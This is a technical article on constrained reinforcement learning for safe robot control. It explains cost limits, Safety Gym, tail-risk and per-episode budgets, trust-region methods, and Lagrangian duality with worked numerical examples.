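# Constrained reinforcement learning: Lagrangian and conservative update methods for safe policy optimisation

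## Rewards, costs and the constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings larger rewards. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which usually counts unsafe events. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost below a fixed limit.

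The standard example is Safety Gym, a collection of tasks in which a simulated robot moves about a cluttered floor. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest task, the robot drives to a marked goal area, the goal moves somewhere else, and this repeats until the episode (one run of the task) ends. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. The floor also has hazard zones and, in the harder layouts, fragile vases. At each time step, the simulator outputs a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The layout changes with each episode, so memorising a safe path does not help.

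Ray and colleagues see two difficulties with subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision. First, a designer knows roughly how many collisions are tolerable, but can't work out before training which penalty will produce that number. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be reckless, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to safe behaviour does nothing to keep the robot within the safety requirement while it is still learning. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A designer can specify that point directly by setting a limit on the cost, but not by setting a penalty.

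Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often guessed penalty weights fail. Their agent, a stand-in for a video game character, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each rule, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination. With the marker rule alone, which hardly interferes with the task, all seven agents obeyed the rule and many also did the task well. With the lava rule added, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave an agent that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 did. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient search than a grid would have wasted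 fewer runs, but the share of successful combinations fell steeply as rules were added.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning in general: a penalty coefficient sets how much of one quantity to trade for another, whereas the requirement specifies a level that one of them must meet. In one of their examples, in which a neural network had to use only half its parameters, finding a workable coefficient took seven full training runs. They also argue that stated limits improve accountability, because anyone can check the finished system against a limit and see when it has been loosened, while lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they accept that a penalty may be better suited to mild preferences.

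Choosing a cost limit still involves some guesswork. Roy and colleagues point to earlier experiments whose designers first had to train an agent without a limit to learn the typical range of costs.

### States, policies and returns

The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. For the robot, a state might be its sensor readings and an action the power it sends to each wheel. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state. In modern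 work the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the definitions that follow. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's responses, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

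Three further functions break the return down by situation. The value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards when the agent follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An advantage of 3 means that the action's expected return is 3 higher than the policy's average in that state. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's choices.

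Replacing the reward at each step with the cost in these formulas gives the expected total cost J_C(π), the cost values V_C and Q_C, and the cost advantage A_C. A positive cost advantage means that an action is more dangerous than the policy's actions are on average.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP together with a cost function and a limit d. The problem is to find a policy that will

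maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit. When there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit, and a feasible policy meets all the limits. In Safety Gym, the environment supplies the cost function, but Ray and colleagues deliberately left the human designer to set the limit.

When the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and episodes have fixed length without discounting, as in Ray and colleagues' experiments, the limit d is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. With discounting, Roy and colleagues show that dividing J_C(π) by the sum of the discount weights gives the frequency of unsafe steps. At γ = 0.99 those weights sum to 100 over an infinite run, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes d = 1. The limit applies to an average over many runs; limits on each step, or on the probability of a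 bad run, are different problems.

A very small example has most of the features that matter. A traveller makes one choice between two roads. The fast road earns 10 and costs 1, the slow road earns 4 and costs 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. A policy here is a single number p, the probability of taking the fast road, and

J = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

J_C = p

Expected reward rises with p, so the traveller should set p as high as the cost limit allows. The best policy takes the fast road with probability 0.2 and earns 4 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2 in expectation. There are only two deterministic policies. "Always fast" has an expected cost of 1, which breaks the limit, and "always slow" is feasible but earns only 4. Randomising therefore earns the traveller 1.2 more than the only feasible deterministic policy.

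Without the cost limit, randomising would bring no benefit. The return of a mixture is a weighted average of the returns of its options, so the best single option does at least as well as any mixture. The same reasoning applies state by state in longer problems, so an MDP with one objective and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal deterministic policy. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) states more generally that a deterministic policy can replace a random one without loss when there is one objective, but that some of the best trade-offs between several objectives may be available only as mixtures. A cost limit has this effect because it can rule out always choosing the option with the highest return while still allowing it to be chosen with a small probability.

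The limit also makes the best action depend on where the agent is likely to start. Suppose half of all journeys begin past the fork, where there is no choice or cost. The expected cost falls to p/2, so the best p doubles to 0.4, although nothing at the fork has changed. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), works through a two-state problem with the same property and concludes that no single memoryless policy is best for every distribution of starting states. An unconstrained MDP does have such a policy.

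Optimal policies under cost limits need fairly little randomness. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied long-run average reward under a single cost limit. They proved that, if any policy can meet the limit, the optimum is either a deterministic policy or one that chooses between two deterministic policies at every step, with a fixed probability. For discounted problems, Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that M limits require at most M more actions than a deterministic policy uses. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) describes the case of one limit, where there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

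There is an exception relevant to robots. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, proved that a deterministic optimum exists when the starting distribution and the transitions are atomless, meaning that no individual state ever has positive probability. The policy can then use the randomness in the state instead of tossing a coin. For example, a traveller whose arrival time at the fork is spread evenly over the hour can take the fast road during the first twelve minutes and the slow road after that.

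Some designers would want a deterministic policy anyway. According to the 2020 post, a system that chooses actions at random raises awkward questions of accountability and explanation, whether it runs a self-driving car or a website. But the post also includes a proof that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. For policies that may randomise, the question reduces to whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

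### From linear programs to policy search

The subject began with those inequalities. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces linear programming for MDPs to three papers of 1960, and MDPs with added constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, as machine learning papers generally do. Kallenberg's history suggests that Altman unified the theory more than he founded it. Altman's worked applications were problems such as controlling a queue, which has its own chapter, rather than robots. Routledge, the publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

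Solving the linear program shows how often the agent should take each action in each state. In the two-road example, let x be the frequency of taking the fast road and y that of taking the slow one. The program is to maximise 10x + 4y subject to x + y = 1, x ≤ 0.2 and x, y ≥ 0. Longer problems also need an equation for each state to balance arrivals and departures. Standard software solves such programs exactly, and dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state then gives the policy.

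This needs one variable for every state-action pair and a table of transition probabilities, which a robot learning by trial and error does not have. Sixteen sensor readings, each rounded to ten levels, give 10¹⁶ states. Policy search is therefore better suited to large problems. The designer fixes the form of the policy, typically a neural network, and the algorithm gradually adjusts its parameters θ.

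The basic tool is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the return fastest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate:

g = average over the data of ∇ log π(a|s) × A(s,a)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took. The agent runs its current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and shifts θ so that actions with positive advantage become likelier and the others rarer.

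Trouble comes with large steps, because the data describe only the states that the current policy visits. The exact gain from switching from π to a new policy π′ is

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A(s,a) over the states π′ visits and the actions π′ takes,

where A is the advantage under the old policy π. Nobody has data from π′ yet. The usual remedy is a surrogate, which keeps the new policy's actions but averages over the states the old policy visits. For a small change the surrogate is accurate, and for a large one it can be badly wrong. Achiam and colleagues note that neural network policies are known to collapse after a bad update.

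An algorithm therefore needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) writes for a single state as

KL(π‖π′) = average over actions drawn from π of log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. For the traveller, moving p from 0.2 to 0.3 gives a divergence of about 0.03, and moving it from 0.2 to 0.9 gives about 1.4. The value depends on the order of the two policies, and papers differ on which comes first. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the theoretical guarantee on improvement holds in either order.

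Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), maximises the surrogate at each update while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy at or below a small number δ. The policies within that distance form the trust region. Limiting the divergence at every state would be impractical, so TRPO limits the average over visited states. Schulman and colleagues call this a heuristic, and in their experiments it performed about as well as the per-state limit.

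*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) observes that TRPO requires a lot of computation because it solves a constrained optimisation problem at every update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), restrains policy changes in a similar way using ordinary gradient steps. Its objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.20 to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Changes that make the surrogate worse still count in full, so the objective is a pessimistic version of the surrogate. PPO removes the incentive to move far from the old policy but, unlike TRPO, sets no firm bound on the distance.

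In their original form, both algorithms ignore cost. The parameters δ and ε limit how fast the policy changes, but not how many vases it breaks. Achiam and colleagues therefore add the requirement that the new policy satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d at each update. This is hard to check because the new policy has never run, so its expected cost has to be estimated from data that a different policy gathered.

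## What a limit on expected cost does and does not guarantee

Suppose a robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 25 per episode. A steady policy takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode. An erratic policy takes none in 39 episodes out of 40, but in the fortieth the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard zone. Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so both are feasible. The limit alone gives a designer no safety reason to prefer one to the other.

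The limit does guarantee that, over thousands of episodes, either policy will average close to 25 unsafe steps per episode. That average is what matters when harm accumulates, like wear on a machine. The limit also caps the chance of a disaster. Because costs are never negative, an average of 25 means that at most one episode in 40 can have a cost of 1,000 (by Markov's inequality), and the erratic policy reaches that bound.

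Such uneven policies occur in practice. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum from varied starting positions. Two standard algorithms met the limit on average cost with policies that favoured reward from some positions and safety from others. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) raises the related concern that rarely visited states contribute so little to the average that a policy can behave dangerously in them and still meet the limit.

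### Stricter limits

A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a budget. A tail-risk constraint caps the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. A state-wise constraint applies to each step separately. An almost-sure constraint requires every episode to stay within the budget with probability one.

| Limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
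|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| At most 1% of episodes above 25 | Met (0%) | Broken (2.5%) |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 25 | Met (25) | Broken (250) |
| No unsafe step at all | Broken in every episode | Broken in 1 episode of 40 |
| Every episode at most 25 | Met | Broken |

A chance constraint doesn't measure the size of an overrun, so an episode costing 26 counts the same as one costing 1,000. Changing the budget can also reverse which policy looks safer. If the budget were 20, the steady policy would exceed it every time, and the erratic one still only 2.5% of the time.

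CVaR does reflect the size of the overrun. The worst 10% of the erratic policy's episodes are one quarter disasters and three quarters harmless, so their average cost is 250. A CVaR limit of 25 also implies a chance constraint that at most 10% of episodes cost more than 25, because otherwise the worst 10% would all cost more than 25, and so would their average.

State-wise limits suit harms that a single step can cause. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car's distance from its surroundings, a drone's altitude, and the torque on a robot arm, where one overload can ruin the hardware. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to meet such limits without a separate safety filter. The agent learns a safety value, which estimates how close it will come to failure from a given state onwards,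 and the method counts reward only up to that value. They proved that, in finite problems, the converged policy stays inside its safe set of states once it is there. Their neural network versions had close to zero violations at test time.

Some of these formulations convert into one another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven formulations. A limit on expected visits to unsafe states is an expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 in those states. A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state has no exact expected-cost equivalent, but an expected-cost limit can be used in its place because that probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain any unsafe step. This substitute can be far too strict. A policy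 with 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 1,000, and none in the rest, easily meets the 1% requirement, but its expected cost of 1 is a hundred times the substitute limit.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues convert constraints only within each of two families, one based on averages and the other on certainty. They note that the second family usually gives more safety and less reward.

### Limiting the worst episodes

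Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, adapted trust region updates to CVaR limits. The difficulty is that CVaR, unlike expected cost, is not a sum of contributions from individual steps, so an ordinary value function does not supply it. Kim and Oh assume that an episode's total discounted cost follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), for which

CVaR = mean + k × standard deviation

where k depends only on α. At their setting of α = 0.125, k is about 1.65. One network learns the expected cost and another the expected square of the total cost, and the two together give the standard deviation.

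At each update, TRC estimates from current data how a small policy change would alter the reward, the mean cost and the mean squared cost. It then looks for the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated CVaR within the limit and the KL divergence within the trust region. If no change qualifies, it reduces CVaR and ignores reward for that update. Kim and Oh proved an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, but the bound includes a term for the distance between the old and new policies. The practical algorithm drops that term, which would force very small steps.

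The Gaussian assumption fits the erratic policy badly. The policy's episode costs have a standard deviation of about 156, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 299 for the worst 10% of episodes, not far from the true 250. For the worst 2.5%, it gives about 390, but the true figure is 1,000.

In Kim and Oh's simulations with three robots, TRC kept its estimated CVaR within the limit and had the best score on every task, measured as reward divided by one plus the number of violations. In ten runs on a real wheeled robot, TRC had no collisions, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the expected-cost method of Achiam and colleagues, hit an obstacle in four. Although ten runs is few, the robot trials are more convincing evidence because the simulated CVaR figures come from the same Gaussian formula that the algorithm uses, so they would leave out any tail risk that the formula misses.

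Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) also limits CVaR, but with an adjustable penalty. On the wheeled robot, it also hit nothing, but its reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC sets its penalty from a network's estimate of the tail, so the penalty stays too small if the network underestimates the risk early in training. The paper proposes setting the penalty from the costs that episodes actually incurred.

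In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured tail costs directly by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten worst. They tested five standard expected-cost algorithms on navigation tasks with a limit of 25, and the worst-case averages ranged from 110 to 455. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost. CPO on one task was the clearest case of a hidden tail, with a mean cost of 19 but a worst-case average of 139.

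On the navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of tighter constraint, including penalties driven by CVaR, but reward collapsed before the tail of the cost distribution came near the limit. Several methods succeeded on running tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when episodes that are both safe and well rewarded are common. A running robot can stay under a speed limit and still earn high reward, whereas safe episodes on the navigation tasks mostly earned little or were rare. But the results split exactly by task type, so some other difference between running and navigation may be responsible.

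### A budget for every episode

Sootla and colleagues enforce an almost-sure limit by adding the unspent budget to the state. Their variable z starts at the limit d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. They set γ_c to 1 in their experiments, so the rule is plain subtraction: with a budget of 25, a robot that has taken 20 unsafe steps has z = 5. Whenever z is below zero, the environment replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty. Any standard algorithm can then train on the modified environment without a separate constraint.

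The extra variable matters because the right action can depend on past costs. A robot that has already taken 24 unsafe steps should detour around a hazard that it might have crossed earlier. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the state but kept the penalty, their double-pendulum agent became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse.

One of the conversions in the survey by Wachi and colleagues uses the same bookkeeping to express an almost-sure budget as a state-wise limit. An episode stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than what remains, so the limit's threshold shrinks as costs accumulate. A designer can't set the threshold in advance because it depends on what has already happened in the episode.

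If the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, an optimal policy that never incurs it is also the best of the policies that keep every episode within budget. No such policy exists where accidents are sometimes unavoidable. In practice, the penalty must be finite. Sootla and colleagues proved that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as the penalty grows, but very large penalties caused problems in training. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of overruns, but some returned when it was raised to 10,000.

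On a simple pendulum task, every test run of the modified algorithms stayed within budget. On Safety Gym, a few runs still went over budget, and average reward was lower than with the expected-cost methods. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of the budget method on dense-hazard navigation, and none brought the tail of the cost distribution within the limit.

### Safety while learning

Each of these limits applies to a single policy, but training produces a long sequence of policies. When training takes place on a real robot rather than in a simulator, the early policies can hurt people as well as the final one. Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms for cumulative limits usually aim for safety after convergence, while those for state-wise limits usually try to guarantee it during training as well. Sootla and colleagues say that their method does not address violations during training.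 A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces these violations by adjusting the budget as training proceeds.

The final policy's violation is max(0, J_C(π) − d). For the whole of training, theoretical papers use two different sums over the successive policies π₁, π₂, …:

signed sum = Σ ( J_C(π_k) − d )

cost regret = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

In the signed sum, episodes below the cost limit cancel episodes above it. With a limit of 25, a run that alternates for 100 episodes between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0 has a signed sum of zero but a cost regret of 50 × 25 = 1,250. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this error cancellation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) points out that when only positive violations count, very safe policies late in training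 cannot make up for large early violations. A bound on cost regret also bounds the signed sum, but not the reverse, so a theorem about "violation" may guarantee much less than it appears to. The usual theorem shows that the sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

Ray and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. They prefer it because it counts every unsafe event and is easy to interpret, but they concede that a wildly oscillating run can have the same cost rate as a steady one, a weakness it shares with the signed sum. Cost regret has a different weakness. Because it uses expected costs, it would be zero even if training used the erratic policy throughout.

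### Discounted costs and episode limits

The textbook constrained problem limits the discounted sum of costs, whereas benchmarks usually limit the undiscounted total for each episode. The two can differ greatly. With γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps at the start of a 1,000-step episode have a discounted cost of about 22. The same 25 steps have a discounted cost of about 2.5 if they are spread evenly over the episode, and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. A designer who converts the episode limit of 25 into a discounted limit of 2.5 is assuming that unsafe steps are evenly spread. A policy could meet the converted limit but exceed the original one by postponing its unsafe steps.

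Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train on discounted costs, but the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) describes CPO's discounted framework as problematic when the limit is undiscounted. It derives a version of CPO for the average cost per step, with its own bound on the worst violation after an update.

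### Choosing the cost and the limit

None of these refinements helps if the cost measures the wrong thing. In Safety Gym's easier goal task, the robot can hit the one vase on the floor at no cost, and in the easier pushing task it can hit a pillar at no cost. A policy with zero cost could therefore break the vase in every episode. The standard cost is also the same for a light touch as for a violent crash, and 25 steps in one hazard zone count the same as 25 separate collisions.

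To the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost, Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function can be learned from human judgements, just as a reward function can. They also conjecture that separating "do" from "don't" makes safety rules easier to learn and reuse, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Constraints are therefore compatible with better ways of specifying harm, but the objection remains, because an agent trained against a flawed cost will still exploit the gaps in it.

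The argument for constraints is that penalties are hard to guess. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post by the same three researchers, describes the alternative: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". This is a good argument when someone can specify an acceptable collision rate, as a regulator or an engineer with a failure budget often can.

The cost limit used in research can be arbitrary. Sootla and colleagues set their Safety Gym limit at the average cost of an agent trained with no constraint, which is convenient for testing but does not show how much harm is tolerable. If a policy is trained on a range of limits, a designer can sometimes compare its behaviour at several of them after training and then choose one. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of double-pendulum policies on limits drawn at random between 5 and 100, and those policies stayed within the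 limit when tested at 40, 60 and 80.

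## Turning the limit into a penalty with Lagrange multipliers

Fixed penalties are hard to use because nobody knows the right weight in advance. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, keep the penalty but let the limit determine its weight. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. A policy that exceeds the limit loses λ for every unit of excess cost, and a policy below the limit gains λ for every unit to spare. With several limits, each has its own multiplier and its own term.

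For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is simply the one with the highest return when the reward at each step is r − λc. Any standard algorithm can look for it. The value that this policy reaches is the dual function:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

Let P\* be the highest return of any feasible policy. D(λ) is never below P\*, because the best feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so the penalty term can only add to its return. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on P\*. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds,

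D\* = min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ),

and the duality gap is D\* − P\*. The dual problem has one unknown for each limit, whereas a neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more. It is also convex: for each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and the highest of a set of straight lines forms a bowl with no false minima.

### The two roads again

In the two-road example, J = 4 + 6p, J_C = p and d = 0.2, so

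L = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.2) = 4 + 0.2λ + (6 − λ)p

When λ is below 6, L rises with p, so the best choice is to take the fast road every time, which gives L = 10 − 0.8λ. When λ is above 6, the best choice is to take the slow road every time, which gives L = 4 + 0.2λ. The dual function is therefore D(λ) = max(10 − 0.8λ, 4 + 0.2λ).

| λ | Always fast | Always slow | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
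| 3 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The lowest value is 5.2, at λ = 6. The traveller earns the same amount under the limit by taking the fast road with probability 0.2, so the gap is zero.

In general, the optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. Here that rate is 6. For any limit d between 0 and 1, the best policy sets p = d and earns 4 + 6d, so loosening the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the best return from 5.2 to 5.8, or 6 per unit of extra allowed cost. Once the limit reaches 1, the traveller can always take the fast road, so loosening the limit further does not raise the return and the optimal multiplier is 0.

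This rate is the slope of the Pareto frontier, the curve of best return against cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced the frontier for eight simulated robot tasks by training policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. On a goal-reaching task, the best fixed multiplier for a cost limit of 10 gave a return of 5.8, and the best for a limit of 25 gave 23.8, so each extra unit of allowed cost added about 1.2 to the return. On a task of running in circles, raising the limit by the same amount increased the return only from 43.4 to 45.2, a difference smaller than the spread between runs at the tighter limit.

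### Why the gap is zero

In general, an optimisation problem can have a positive duality gap. Convexity is the usual guarantee against one, but reinforcement learning lacks it. Suppose a traveller meets two forks in a row and earns 1 only by turning right at both, while a left turn ends the journey. A policy that turns right with probability q at each fork earns q² on average. "Always left" earns 0 and "always right" earns 1, but the policy halfway between them, q = 0.5, earns only 0.25. In a convex maximisation problem, the halfway policy would earn at least 0.5, the average of the other two.

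Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero all the same. Their proof describes a policy by how often each state and action occurs, instead of by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t and the factor 1 − γ makes the total 1. These are the frequencies that the linear program solves for, with later steps counting for less. The return and the cost are then weighted sums:

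J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a)

Both are linear in ρ, so averaging two occupancy measures averages their returns and their costs.

The set of occupancy measures is also convex, so the average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy. At the two forks, suppose the traveller tosses a coin at the start to choose between "always left" and "always right". Half of the journeys turn right at the first fork, and every journey that reaches the second fork turns right there. A policy without the initial coin toss can reproduce these frequencies by turning right with probability 0.5 at the first fork and 1 at the second. It earns 0.5, the average of what the two original policies earn. In general, such a policy can be found in the same way as a policy is read off the solution of a linear program.

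*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this "hidden convexity". With finitely many states and actions, the proof needs no further steps. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) explains that the occupancy measures then form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) and the constrained problem is a linear program over it, so the duality gap is zero by linear programming duality.

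For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues look at how the best return, P(d), depends on the limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy whose cost is no higher than the average of the limits and whose return is the average of the two best returns. P at the halfway limit is therefore at least the average of P at the two limits. The same holds for any other weighting, so P is concave, meaning its curve never bends upwards.

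Paternain and colleagues finish with a theorem from convex analysis, but with a single limit, a tangent line is enough. At any point of a concave curve, other than an endpoint, there is a straight line that touches the curve and never passes below it. Let λ\* be the slope of this line at d. A policy with cost J_C(π) can't earn more than P(J_C(π)), which lies on or below the line, so

J(π) ≤ P(d) + λ\*(J_C(π) − d) for every policy π.

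Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ\*) ≤ P(d) for every policy, so D(λ\*) ≤ P(d). Since D is never below P(d), D(λ\*) = P(d). The optimal multiplier is a marginal value because it is the slope of the curve.

When the objective is the long-run average reward, stationary policies starting from a fixed state may miss some points on the boundary of the polytope. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, these policies still reach all its corners and its interior. This is enough to keep the duality gap at zero.

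### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded. If every reward has absolute value at most B, every return has absolute value at most B/(1 − γ), so it is valid to rearrange the proof's sum over time into a sum over states and actions. If the reward could double at every step, the return could be infinite with a discount factor of 0.99. Costs that are always 0 or 1 are bounded.

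Some policy must also have a cost strictly below the limit, a requirement called Slater's condition. Suppose a driver chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earns a, and causes damage a², with a damage limit of 0. The only feasible speed is 0, which earns nothing. For any λ of at least 0.5, the speed that maximises a − λa² is 1/(2λ), so D(λ) = 1/(4λ). This approaches the correct value of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is optimal. The cause is that the frontier, P(d) = √d, is infinitely steep at d = 0. This difficulty does not arise in finite problems, because their frontiers consist of straight segments. On the two roads with a limit of 0, for example, any λ of 6 or more gives the correct value of 4. If no policy can meet the limit at all, D(λ) decreases without bound as λ grows.

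The size of the safety margin also matters. If some policy π̄ has a cost at least ξ below the limit, its Lagrangian at λ\* is at least J(π̄) + λ\*ξ. With a zero gap, this cannot exceed P\*, so

λ\* ≤ (P\* − J(π̄))/ξ

*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) derives a bound of this form for a variant of the problem that rewards randomness. In the two-road example, "always slow" has a margin of 0.2, so the bound is (5.2 − 4)/0.2 = 6, which equals the exact multiplier. P\* is unknown in practice, so *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest possible return instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives λ\* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ). At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 for a margin of 1 and 1,000 for a margin of 0.1.

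The remaining premise is that the set of policies is rich enough. If the traveller cannot randomise, the best feasible return falls to 4. The dual function stays the same, because either "always fast" or "always slow" maximises the Lagrangian at every λ. The dual problem therefore still gives 5.2, leaving a gap of 1.2. Rozada and colleagues note that in finite problems, restricting policies to deterministic ones makes the occupancy problem non-convex. They also prove that the gap is zero for deterministic policies when the starting distribution and the transitions are atomless, in which case randomness in the state can replace a coin toss.

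A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters has action probabilities that differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. With one limit, and with rewards and costs no larger than B and B_C, they proved that the network's dual value is at most P\* and at least

P\* − (B + λB_C) × ε/(1 − γ)

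where λ is the optimal multiplier for a limit tightened by B_C ε/(1 − γ). With B = B_C = 1, λ = 6 and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 costs at most 0.7, out of a maximum possible return of 100. An ε of 0.05 could cost 35. If no policy can meet the tightened limit, λ is infinite and the bound is useless.

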